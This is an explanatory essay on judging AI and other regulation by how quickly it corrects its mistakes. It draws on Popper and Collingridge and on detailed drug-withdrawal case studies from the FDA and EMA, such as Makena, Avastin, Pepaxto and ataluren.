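# Judging AI Governance by How Quickly It Corrects Its Mistakes

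## What does it mean to judge a regulator by how fast it corrects its errors?

A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces the rules for an activity, such as which medicines a company may sell, how much capital a bank must hold, or what a website owes its users. Legislatures do part of the same work when they write such rules into statute. All of these bodies sometimes make wrong decisions, and critics usually judge them by how often they do so, a standard called error avoidance. Judging them by error correction means expecting wrong decisions and measuring how long each one lasts before somebody finds it and changes it for the better. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators are writing rules for systems whose abilities change within months, and some of their assumptions will turn out to be false.

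The two standards can rank the same regulators differently, as an invented example shows. Two countries each license 100 new pesticides. Northland's agency studies every product for years and gets only 5 wrong, but it rarely reviews its decisions, and its average mistake stands for 10 years. Southland's agency works faster and gets 10 wrong, but it corrects each mistake after 2 years. Northland does better on error avoidance because it makes half as many mistakes. Southland does better on the total number of years that wrong decisions stand, with 10 × 2 = 20 against Northland's 5 × 10 = 50. If a year of error does the same harm in both countries, Southland would have to make 25 mistakes to do as badly as Northland.

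The result depends heavily on that "if". Irreversible harm is the most obvious problem for any standard based on speed. If a pesticide poisons an aquifer in its first month, nothing the agency does in year two will undo the damage. The calculation also leaves out what Southland spends on monitoring its old decisions and what its farmers lose each time the rules change.

A regulator can err by allowing something it should have restricted (an over-permissive error) or by restricting something it should have allowed (an over-restrictive error). In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned cyclamates, sweeteners then common in diet drinks, because rats on heavy doses had developed bladder cancer. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, counted the ban as a mistake, noting that the researchers had tested cyclamates in combination with other chemicals, that later studies failed to confirm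 the result, and that the food and drink industries lost an estimated $120 million.

Over-permissive errors are usually easier to notice because the people they injure can complain. When a regulator is too restrictive, the people who never got the product mostly don't know what they missed. The restriction can also prevent anyone from collecting the data that would show it was a mistake, because nobody can study the everyday effects of a product that nobody may sell. The evidence then has to come from laboratories or from countries that allowed the product. A regulator could well fix one kind of error quickly and the other slowly, and a single average correction time would hide the difference.

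Regulators also differ in how they reach their initial decisions. A fast-moving body takes little time to get from a proposal to a binding decision, while a deliberative body must consult, assess or win several agreements before it can bind anyone. A minister who can ban a product by order is near the fast end of this range. The European Union's legislature, where the Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, is near the deliberative end. A body that decides quickly may also correct itself quickly, as Southland does, perhaps because it can use the same short procedure to revise its decisions. But it may also never review them, and only evidence can settle which is more common.

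### From Popper to Collingridge

The idea starts with the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), a fallibilist who held that all knowledge, including knowledge of society, is conjecture that may prove false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains how he applied this view to politics. What people know affects how a society develops, and nobody can predict what people will know later, because predicting it would mean already knowing it. So nobody can predict the course of a society, and a reformer who relies entirely on a forecast will be surprised by what happens. Popper instead proposed "piecemeal social engineering", which means changing one institution at a time to address a concrete problem such as unemployment, watching what happens, and adjusting. He thought this would bring science into politics, since "the whole secret of scientific method is a readiness to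 learn ...".

On this view, small reforms do less damage when they fail, and their failures are easier to see. "If they go wrong, the damage is not very great," Popper wrote of plans for single institutions, in a passage that the personal website leontrolski reproduces. An article at Econlib quotes his advice to keep "comparing the results expected with the results achieved" and to avoid reforms so complex that nobody can disentangle causes and effects. But the same article argues that America's health-care system acquired its serious flaws through this sort of piecemeal change. Small steps make each error easy to fix without ensuring that anybody fixes it.

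Popper treated government in the same way. He wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, and he valued democracy mainly because voters can dismiss a government without bloodshed. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch extended the test from rulers to policies, writing that systems of government should be judged by "their ability to remove bad ones that are already there". *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011), a post on the Thousand Nations blog, quotes this passage and comments that democracy is very good at removing bad leaders and terrible at removing bad policies. The blog favours competition between governments, and the post offers no data for its claim, but it does point to a real gap, since few countries have a routine for ending a rule that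 is comparable to an election, which can end a government in a day.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the argument to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) quotes and reconstructs his best-known idea, the dilemma of control, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. Now everyone can see the harms, but change is hard because so many other things have come to depend on the car, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control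 of Technological Risks* points out that experience refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which controlling technology would be impossible, but accepts that the tension is real.

Collingridge thought standard decision theory was hopeless for a new technology. The theory requires people to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, and pick the option with the best expected result. He argued that people deciding about a new technology act under ignorance, because they cannot even list what might happen. But they can know something about the decision itself, such as how long a failure would take to show and how much it would cost to undo. He therefore advised them to prefer highly corrigible decisions. A decision is highly corrigible if people would find out soon, and without spending much, that it was wrong, and if the losses from the mistake are low and can be "eliminated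 quickly and at little expense".

So corrigibility depends not only on speed but also on the costs of finding, bearing and removing the mistake. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* traces the idea back to Popper and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who recommended making policy in small steps. It also recovers some of Collingridge's terms. Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy. A technology is insensitive to error when a wrong choice that is quickly found and remedied leaves people almost as well off as the right one would have. Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle.

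Collingridge had technologies in mind, but much of this carries over to regulations. Rules entrench themselves too. Firms hire compliance staff and design products around the text, and a company that has already paid to comply may come to like a rule that keeps cheaper rivals out. Corrigibility also has a price, and Croy objects that nobody can say how much of it to buy without some of the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out. (Researchers in AI safety use the same word for something else: they call an AI system corrigible if it lets its operators correct, retrain or shut it down. Collingridge's term describes decisions.)

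The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar position while writing about risk. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Days later, Wildavsky (1979) contrasted two ways of handling danger in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. Under trial and error, people try something, see what goes wrong and learn to overcome it. Under "trial without error", nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought no one could give that guarantee for anything new. People can imagine endless harms, and ruling them out one by one is extremely expensive. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more existing errors remain.

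Wildavsky did not want society to rely entirely on repairing harm after it occurred, because he thought this would overload its capacity to respond. He called prevention "anticipation" and recovery "resilience", and asked for a balance between them, with anticipation reserved for the most likely or most dangerous harms. In his book *Searching for Safety*, he again accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually the better strategy.

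Wildavsky's argument favors permission because he was defending the freedom to try new technologies. The error-correction standard need not favor permission, because a restriction is also a trial if the regulator sets out to learn whether it works and lifts it when it doesn't.

### The three clocks

"How fast" needs a start and a finish. Economists met the same problem earlier, in the debate over whether governments can smooth out booms and slumps. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the total delay into the lag before anyone recognises a need for action, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between the action and its effects. Friedman was writing about shocks to an economy. For a regulator's own mistakes a similar split gives:

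correction time = detection time + decision time + unwinding time

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | the body makes the decision | the first credible evidence of error appears |
| Decision time | that evidence appears | the body chooses to change the decision |
| Unwinding time | the body makes that choice | the old decision stops having effect |

Two Canadian drugs show why the split is worth the trouble. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, recorded when Health Canada, the national regulator, approved each drug, when it first issued a serious safety warning, and when the drug left the market. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause muscle breakdown, went 1,244 days from approval to warning and then only 23 days from warning to withdrawal. Sibutramine, a weight-loss drug with cardiovascular risks, got its warning after 454 days and stayed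 on sale for another 3,117, or about eight and a half years. Better monitoring might have helped with cerivastatin. It would have done little about sibutramine, where most of the delay came after the regulator had already warned doctors. (The warning date is a stand-in. A regulator issues a warning because it already has evidence, so the true detection time was shorter in both cases and the decision time longer.)

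The hardest date to set is the one on which credible evidence appears. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) used the first published report of a suspected reaction, and found a median of 6 years from then to the first withdrawal anywhere in the world. One doctor's account of one patient proves very little, which is a reason to start the clock at the first controlled study instead. But for 330 of the 462 drugs, case reports were the best evidence anyone had before the withdrawal, so under that rule the clock would never have started for them. Still, many suspected reactions turn out to be coincidence, and an early report looks credible mainly in hindsight. The 6 years therefore include both delay and the time needed to work out whether the drug was causing the reaction.

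The other dates can also mislead. A statute may not apply until two or three years after the legislature adopts it. Until then, experience cannot show how it works in practice, although critics may already find faults in the text. A vote to repeal does not complete the correction if the old duties continue through a transition period. The last measure tracks how long the decision remains in effect, but the harm can last longer, as when a patient still has liver damage after the drug that caused it is withdrawn.

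Friedman also warned that if the lags are long and vary a lot, a remedy for a slump can arrive after recovery has begun and become one more random disturbance. Similarly, a regulator that takes eight years to fix a rule may be fixing it for a market that no longer exists.

### When a reversal is a correction

A reversal is any undoing of a decision, and only some reversals correct a mistake. A regulator that changed its mind every year would score very well if we counted only the days between each decision and its reversal. To call a decision an error, an observer needs evidence other than the reversal itself.

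A regulator's own admission of a mistake is good evidence, because few institutions confess to mistakes they have not made. But admissions are scarce, and officials who fear blame will describe a retreat as an "update". A finding by a court, an auditor or an independent inquiry avoids that problem, though courts mostly rule on whether a body had the power to act and followed the proper procedure, so a judge can strike down a sensible rule or uphold a useless one. Later data can also show whether a rule achieved its stated aim. If a legislature passed a rule to reduce fraud and fraud did not fall, an observer can conclude that the rule failed without relying on personal views about what regulation is for. The cyclamate ban is an example, since its purpose was to prevent cancer and later studies did not support the link. A decision may need to change even if it was reasonable given the evidence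 at the time.

Even experts with similar aims disagree about particular cases. Of the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues traced, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. This suggests that regulators often read the same evidence differently, but the figures overstate the disagreement because the researchers did not know where each drug had been sold. A single regulator sometimes reverses its own decision. Canada's regulator took amphetamine salts off the market on 9 February 2005 and allowed them back on 24 August. Unless the facts changed in between, at most one of those decisions corrected an error.

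Changes of government produce the most misleading cases. A new administration that scraps its predecessor's rule may have learned that the rule failed, or it may simply want something else, and the time taken to repeal the rule doesn't show which. Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, acknowledged that the majority's verdict on a government may be wrong: "We do not even say that it will usually be right." A fair test of whether a repeal is a correction is whether the evidence would have persuaded someone who shared the rule's original aim. If only the aim changed, the repeal is a reversal.

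### Correcting a decision and correcting a rule

When a regulator withdraws a drug, it corrects one decision without changing the law on drug approval. The agency that approved the drug generally has the power to withdraw it, and the change mainly affects the drug's maker and patients. Amending a statute is a bigger job because it requires a majority and time in the legislature's schedule, and it changes the duties of everyone under the law, including firms that spent money to comply with the old version.

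Mistakes in a rule are also harder to detect. Doctors can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, but a national rule usually covers everybody at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Popper's worry about disentangling causes and effects therefore applies fully.

AI policy mostly needs this harder kind of correction. Legislators have chiefly imposed general duties on whole classes of AI systems and developers, and seldom licensed single products, so there are few individual approvals to withdraw. Several writers on AI governance therefore want rules that can change. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, call for institutions rebuilt around "the constant need to observe, learn, and adjust". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that regulators treat their rules as provisional, judge them by what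 happens in the whole system instead of whether firms followed procedure, and have the authority to adapt them.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent AI governance frameworks already contain mechanisms for adaptation, and it favours open-ended standards over prescriptive rules. If a law requires developers to take "reasonable" precautions, for example, the regulator can tighten or relax its demands case by case, which is faster than amending a rule. However, firms are then less certain what the law requires of them, and outside observers have no obvious date for a correction that leaves the text unchanged. Delegated acts are an intermediate option, since they let the European Commission change the text of non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative process.

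This affects how well evidence from one field applies to another. Drug withdrawals are unusually easy to date, and each one corrects a single decision. A statute with an equally serious flaw would probably take longer to correct.

### The errors missing from the record

Anyone who collects corrections and averages their speed runs into a statistical problem called censoring. The collection leaves out errors that nobody has corrected, so it includes errors from recent years only if somebody corrected them fast.

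The effect can be large. Suppose that a regulator's errors take 2, 10 or 20 years to correct, in equal shares, and that this never changes. A researcher gathers every correction made up to 2026. All three groups of errors from 2000 have been corrected by then, and their average delay is almost 11 years. For errors from 2010, the 20-year group is still missing, so the average drops to 6 years. For errors from 2020, only the 2-year group has been corrected, so the average is 2 years. Correction time appears to have fallen from almost 11 years to 2, even though the regulator has not become any faster.

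Statisticians call a case "censored" when they know it exists and is still open, and "truncated" when it is absent from the data altogether. Uncorrected regulatory errors are mostly truncated, since no list of them exists. The same problem occurs in medical data. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that in an epidemic, a sample of finished hospital stays includes recent patients only if their stay was short, and that the distortion gets worse while case numbers are growing exponentially. A field in which legislators pass more rules every year has the same weakness. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, describe truncation in drug-safety records, where patients whose reaction comes after the date of analysis are missing. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, on ear, nose and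 throat research, notes that unseen future retractions weaken years-to-retraction as a measure of efficiency.

The drug studies are open to the same distortion. Lexchin followed some drugs for 23 years and others for little more than 3, and cautioned that more withdrawals might come, especially among the newer drugs. The slowest withdrawal, of a synthetic salmon calcitonin, took 7,750 days, or over 21 years. A drug that Health Canada approved in 2005 could not have shown such a delay, because the data ended in October 2013. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of 18 years from launch to first withdrawal across all their drugs, and 10 years for those launched after 1960. They credit adverse-reaction reports appearing sooner, and better reporting very likely did help. But some of the apparent progress could be censoring, since the slowest withdrawals among the newer drugs had yet to happen.

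Waiting solves part of the problem. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* deliberately chose treatments that had been on the market for 15 to 35 years, and cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or leaving the market within 25 years. Researchers who don't want to wait that long can choose a shorter window, such as five years, and measure what share of decisions at least five years old the regulator reversed within five years of making them. Starting with all decisions instead of all corrections also helps. Lexchin did this and found that 22 of 528 new drugs, or 4.2%, eventually came off the market.

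However long the observation window, it won't reveal errors that are never corrected. In Lexchin's percentages, a harmful drug that is never withdrawn looks the same as a safe one. For the same reason, a regulator can have a short average correction time because it finds only its most obvious mistakes, and a regulator that never admits a mistake has no correction time to measure. The problem is acute for AI law because its main statutes are only a few years old, so any correction to them so far has necessarily been fast.

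## How quickly do drug regulators reverse their mistakes?

Medicines are a good place to start measuring correction time, because their withdrawals are so easy to date. The 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues traced include 286 launched after 1960. For these newer drugs, the median was 4 years from launch to the first published report of a suspected adverse reaction, and 3 more years from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere. (The median from launch to withdrawal was 10 years and not 7, because the medians of two lopsided distributions don't add up.)

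First reports of side effects came sooner over the decades, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently fall among drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose side effects quickly appeared in journals left the market no sooner after the first report than drugs whose side effects took years to emerge.

So detection time fell, but decision time, roughly speaking, did not. One explanation is that regulators are slow to act on warnings. That seems fair for a drug like sibutramine, which stayed on sale in Canada for eight and a half years after the official warning. But the evidence behind withdrawals has also changed. Case reports were the best evidence available for 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, compared with 35% (9 of 26) of those launched between 2000 and 2008. Controlled studies take years to run, so a regulator that waits for one may take as long as its predecessors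 did but make a better decision.

A medicine can be withdrawn within weeks of an official warning. Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, checked 185 new medicines that the EU authorised from 2001 to 2010 against the safety letters that agencies in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom sent to doctors. By April 2013, five of the medicines had come off the market in at least two of those countries. Laropiprant was withdrawn about two weeks after its letter and sitaxentan about a month after. Rimonabant, which had psychiatric side effects, was withdrawn after two letters and about 15 months. These intervals may make the regulators look faster than they were, since an agency that writes to doctors two weeks before a withdrawal was probably already close to a decision.

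Manufacturers make some of these corrections. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, sometimes over safety and often because the drug had stopped selling. Some of regulators' apparent speed therefore comes from companies' willingness to stop selling their own drugs.

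### Approve first, check later

America's accelerated approval procedure comes close to building error correction into the approval itself. The FDA created it in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, to get drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A company first shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement (tumour shrinkage, for example) that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The FDA then approves the drug for a particular use, called an indication, and usually requires the company to run a further trial to confirm the benefit by an agreed date. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably,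 the FDA can ask the company to give up the indication. A company that refuses faces formal withdrawal proceedings, and the drug can stay on sale until they end.

Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, after a median of 3.10 years. Another 30 had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.82 years, and 34 had no outcome yet.

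Conversion was faster for drugs whose confirmatory trial showed longer survival, taking a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. A large benefit generally takes less time to show up in a trial. Incentives probably matter too, because a company that expects good results wants them soon, while one that expects bad results earns money from every month of delay.

The start date of the confirmatory trial made an even bigger difference. Among indications that had been converted or withdrawn, the median time to that outcome was 2.98 years if the trial was already under way at approval and 5.98 years if it was not. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found a similar gap among withdrawals alone, with 3.81 years if the trial was under way and 7.31 if it was not, though they had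 only 31 withdrawals to compare. Nobody assigned the start dates at random, and a company with a promising drug and plenty of money may both start its trial early and run it well.

Still, starting a trial early probably makes some difference, since a trial can't detect anything until it begins. Approval can also make the trial harder to run. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* (Vallano, Pontes and Agustí, 2023) points out that recruiting volunteers may become impractical once the product is available, presumably because few patients will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

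Not all of the 31 withdrawals corrected a proven mistake. Tibau and colleagues attribute 12 to a lack of benefit, 10 to concerns about safety or efficacy, and 9 to missing confirmatory data. In those nine cases, the company had failed to show that the approval was right, which is a good reason to withdraw the approval but doesn't prove that the drug was useless.

Has the FDA become faster? Beakes-Read and colleagues, who all worked for the drug company Amgen, grouped accelerated approvals for every disease by the decade in which the FDA granted them:

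| Approved in | Approvals | Withdrawn by end of 2021 | Median years to withdrawal | Still awaiting confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 6 | 10.4 | 2 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 12 | 9.7 | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 14 | 3.5 | 102 |

Beakes-Read and colleagues call the drop to 3.5 years a significant improvement and credit it partly to the FDA's efforts. But censoring would have produced a large drop anyway. When the data ended on 31 December 2021, none of the latest approvals was more than ten years old, and 102 of the 167 were still open.

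A fairer comparison is the share of approvals that ended within ten years. Of the 52 approvals from the first decade, six were withdrawn, and half of those withdrawals took 10.4 years or longer, so at most 3 approvals (6%) ended within ten years. Of the 167 approvals from the latest decade, 14 (8%) had already ended, and most of the group was still years short of the ten-year mark. The FDA probably did get faster, but it may instead have approved more drugs that deserved withdrawal, and these counts can't separate the two explanations.

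Publicity may have helped, and it required no change in the law. FDA officials use the term "dangling approvals" for drugs that remain on the market although their trials did not confirm a benefit. In April 2021 the agency asked its cancer advisory committee to review six of them in public, and companies gave up four dangling approvals over the following months.

### When the company refuses

Companies usually comply when the FDA asks them to withdraw an accelerated approval. According to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024), the agency had forced only three such withdrawals by February 2024.

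| | Avastin (breast cancer) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Failed trial known | November 2009 | 2019 | By October 2021 |
| Formal proposal to withdraw | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final decision | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Proposal to final decision | 11 months | 30 months | 7 months |

The dispute over Avastin (bevacizumab), a cancer drug made by Genentech, concerned only its use in advanced breast cancer. The Federal Register's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab* (2011) gives most of the dates. The FDA approved this use on 22 February 2008, when two trials that could confirm the benefit were already running. Genentech submitted their results on 16 November 2009. Thirteen months later, the FDA's drug centre concluded that the trials did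 not confirm a benefit and proposed withdrawal. Genentech requested a hearing, arguing that the approval should stand while it ran another trial. The FDA granted the request in 38 days and held the hearing in June 2011. According to The ASCO Post's *FDA commissioner announces decision on bevacizumab*, the advisory committee voted 6–0 for withdrawal at the hearing, after voting 12–1 for it at an earlier meeting. The commissioner made the withdrawal final that November.

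Detection therefore took about 21 months and the decision another 24. (A proposal from one of the FDA's centres does not end an approval, so the hearing counts here as part of decision time.)

Correcting the mistake took far longer with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011, based on a trial of 463 women. The confirmatory trial reported in 2019, three years late, so detection took about eight years. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that, among the 1,708 women in the confirmatory trial, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo, and that the newborns did no better.

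The decision took roughly four more years, partly because of real disagreement. The advisory committee that met in October 2019 split 9–7 in favour of withdrawal. The company argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and a later meta-analysis found that the drug's active ingredient did reduce early births among high-risk women. But the FDA's drug centre checked and found no sign that differences between the two groups of women could explain the failure. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, reports that when an advisory committee voted again in October 2022, 13 of its 15 voting members said the evidence did not show that Makena worked, one said it did, and one abstained.

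Scientific doubt explains only part of the delay. The drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing, while the two sides argued over documents and the agency chose committee members and settled the wording of the questions. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* compares this with the 207 days the FDA spent reviewing the successful application; withdrawal took more than four times as long. Pink Sheet's *Makena Vs. Avastin* measures from each drug's first advisory committee meeting, and by that measure the process took more than twice as long for Makena as for Avastin.

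The FDA announced its decision to withdraw Makena's approval on 5 April 2023, and the approval ended the same day. Covis, which owned the drug by then, had asked for time to let current patients finish their courses and to sell its remaining stock, but the agency refused. Of the twelve years Makena spent on the market, about eight were spent detecting the mistake, four deciding what to do about it, and almost none unwinding the approval. A faster withdrawal procedure could at best have saved most of the four years spent deciding.

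### The 2022 reform

Congress rewrote the procedure in December 2022, but the change did not apply to Makena because that case was already open. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards, and companies must report on progress every six months. To withdraw an approval, the agency must now explain its proposal, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. It has to convene an advisory committee only if the company asks for one and no such committee has already considered the issue. The law set no time limits for these withdrawal steps.

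The first drug to go through the new procedure was Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Its confirmatory trial had failed, and patients taking Pepaxto appeared to die sooner than those taking the comparison drug. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023, and the FDA issued its final decision 231 days later, on 23 February 2024.

That is much faster than Makena's 30 months and somewhat faster than Avastin's 11, but it covers only the last part of the process. Targeted Oncology's *FDA revokes melphalan flufenamide approval citing efficacy safety concerns* reports that US sales of Pepaxto stopped on 22 October 2021 because of the trial. The FDA reached its final decision 28 months after that, which is longer than Avastin took under the old rules. Most of those months passed before the company received its formal notice, and many passed before Congress had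 acted. An advisory committee had also voted 14–2 against the drug in September 2022, so the FDA didn't have to spend time convening one after the proposal.

The delay mattered less for patients than it would have with Makena, since the drug was no longer on sale, but it did affect the company's options. The manufacturer had agreed to withdraw Pepaxto voluntarily and then changed its mind. In Pink Sheet's *Fighting Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Hinders Other Sponsors' Applications, FDA's Pazdur Says*, Richard Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer centre, said this was possible because the agency had been too slow to complete the "arcane" paperwork for a removal. The new route is still laborious, and Pazdur said it had taken more than 60 meetings, according to Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

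Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that in December 2024 the FDA issued draft guidance saying it intends to convene an advisory committee whenever it considers withdrawing an accelerated approval. If the committee meets before the formal proposal, a count that starts with the proposal would leave out the committee's preparation time, which could make future cases look faster than they are. One case is too few to judge the withdrawal procedure. The power to require an early trial may matter more, because it affects how long a mistake takes to detect, and eight years were lost at that stage with Makena.

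### The FDA and the European Medicines Agency

In the EU, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose expert committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. This takes longer than an American review. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe, Desai and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 new cancer therapies that both the FDA and the EU approved between 2010 and 2019. The median review took 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe, including about two months between the committee's opinion and the Commission's decision. The FDA approved 85 of the 89 first, and European patients waited a median of 241 days longer.

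The FDA also acted on less published evidence. It approved 35 of the therapies before their main trial had appeared in a journal, and Europe did so for 8. If speed leads to more mistakes, the difference ought to show up in later withdrawals. The best place to look is among the provisional approvals, which both sides grant:

| | FDA accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
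| Granted | 31 | 23 |
| Converted to regular approval | 19 | 10 |
| Withdrawn | 3 | 1 |
| Still provisional | 9 | 12 |

Lythgoe and colleagues conclude that the FDA's shorter reviews and earlier approvals lead to more drugs being withdrawn from the market. Three FDA withdrawals against one in Europe is much too little evidence to support that. If the four withdrawals had been distributed at random among these 54 authorisations, the FDA would have had at least three of them about 43% of the time. The FDA's approvals were also older on average, which left more time for withdrawals, and more than half of the European approvals were still unresolved.

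Even a solid difference would be hard to interpret. More withdrawals could mean that the FDA makes more mistakes, or that it catches more of the ones it makes. Pepaxto illustrates the problem, because the FDA's decision left the drug's EU authorisation in place, as OncLive's *FDA confirms decision to withdraw melphalan flufenamide approval in multiple myeloma* notes. Someone counting withdrawals would record one American error, now corrected, and no European one. Perhaps Europe has failed to correct a mistake. Perhaps the Americans have made a second one by removing a drug that helps some patients. (Both regulators could also be right, if they authorised it for different groups of patients.)

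### Does yearly renewal remove failed drugs?

A conditional authorisation lets a medicine onto the EU market with less complete data than usual, on condition that the company supplies the rest. It expires after one year unless the Commission renews it, so in form it is a sunset clause. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date and continues until someone acts to end it. On paper, it should be easier for the EU to drop a drug that has failed its trial, because the regulator only has to decline to renew the authorisation.

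Vallano and colleagues argue that conditional authorisations should be reversible but barely are in practice. One of their two cases is olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue cancers, which received conditional authorisation in 2016 after exceptional results in a single mid-stage trial. The larger trial failed in early 2019, and the drug left the EU market that year. By then, thousands of European patients had received it, at a cost of more than €30 million. This correction was quick by the standards of the field, but that had more to do with a clear trial result and a cooperative company than with the yearly renewal of the authorisation.

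Ataluren is a better test, because its trials were inconclusive and its maker wanted to keep selling it. The drug is for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys and has few treatments. The European Commission gave it conditional authorisation in 2014 without conclusive evidence that it worked, and later trials were also inconclusive. In 2023 it was still on sale, at more than €200,000 per patient per year. The EMA's committee recommended against renewal that September, and the Commission declined to renew in March 2025, more than ten years after the first authorisation.

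The renewal requirement eventually removed ataluren, but only after the drug had been renewed repeatedly. Part of the reason may be that the yearly review, as Lythgoe and colleagues describe it, checks whether the company is meeting its obligations on time, and a company can run every trial it promised without showing that its drug works. Each year, the regulator could ask for another study and avoid taking a treatment away from desperate families. About eighteen months passed between the committee's first negative recommendation and the Commission's decision not to renew the drug.

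Two cases that Vallano and colleagues picked to make a point can't show how renewal performs in general. A drug whose approval ended before a second year because renewal was approaching would also be hard to spot. Wider evidence suggests that doubts about a drug often last for years, so a renewal date can force regulators to decide before they have the evidence they need. Vallano and colleagues cite a follow-up of 68 cancer indications that the EMA approved between 2009 and 2013 through all routes, not only the conditional one. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, it was still uncertain whether 33 of them helped patients live longer or better.

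### Seventy-nine days

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a much faster reversal. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for certain patients hospitalised with COVID-19. It had little evidence beyond laboratory work and reports from small groups of patients. On 24 April it warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On 5 June the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

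The split of the 79 days between detection and decision depends on what counts as credible evidence of error. If the safety warning counts, detection took 27 days and the decision took 52. If only the RECOVERY result counts, detection took 69 days and the decision took 10. Either way, the reversal was far faster than Makena's.

The FDA had several advantages here that it lacked with Makena. Thousands of patients were hospitalised with COVID-19, and most recovered or died within weeks, so a trial could produce a result in one season. The law let the agency revoke an emergency authorisation without a hearing. A government body had requested the authorisation, so no manufacturer was fighting to keep it. Few of these conditions hold for an ordinary drug. The revocation also had a limited effect, because hydroxychloroquine remained approved for malaria and lupus and doctors could still prescribe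 it for other purposes.

The quick reversal does not make the original authorisation a good decision, because patients took a drug that didn't help them and could hurt them when they might have been joining trials.

### Do deadlines cause mistakes?

The FDA made its hydroxychloroquine decision in an emergency, but it also faces time pressure in normal times. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it has committed to target dates for finishing reviews. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies. One found that the fees cut the average review time by 34%, beyond the effect of the extra resources they funded. Another attributed the faster reviews to staffing, estimating that every 100 additional employees shortened reviews by 3.3 months.

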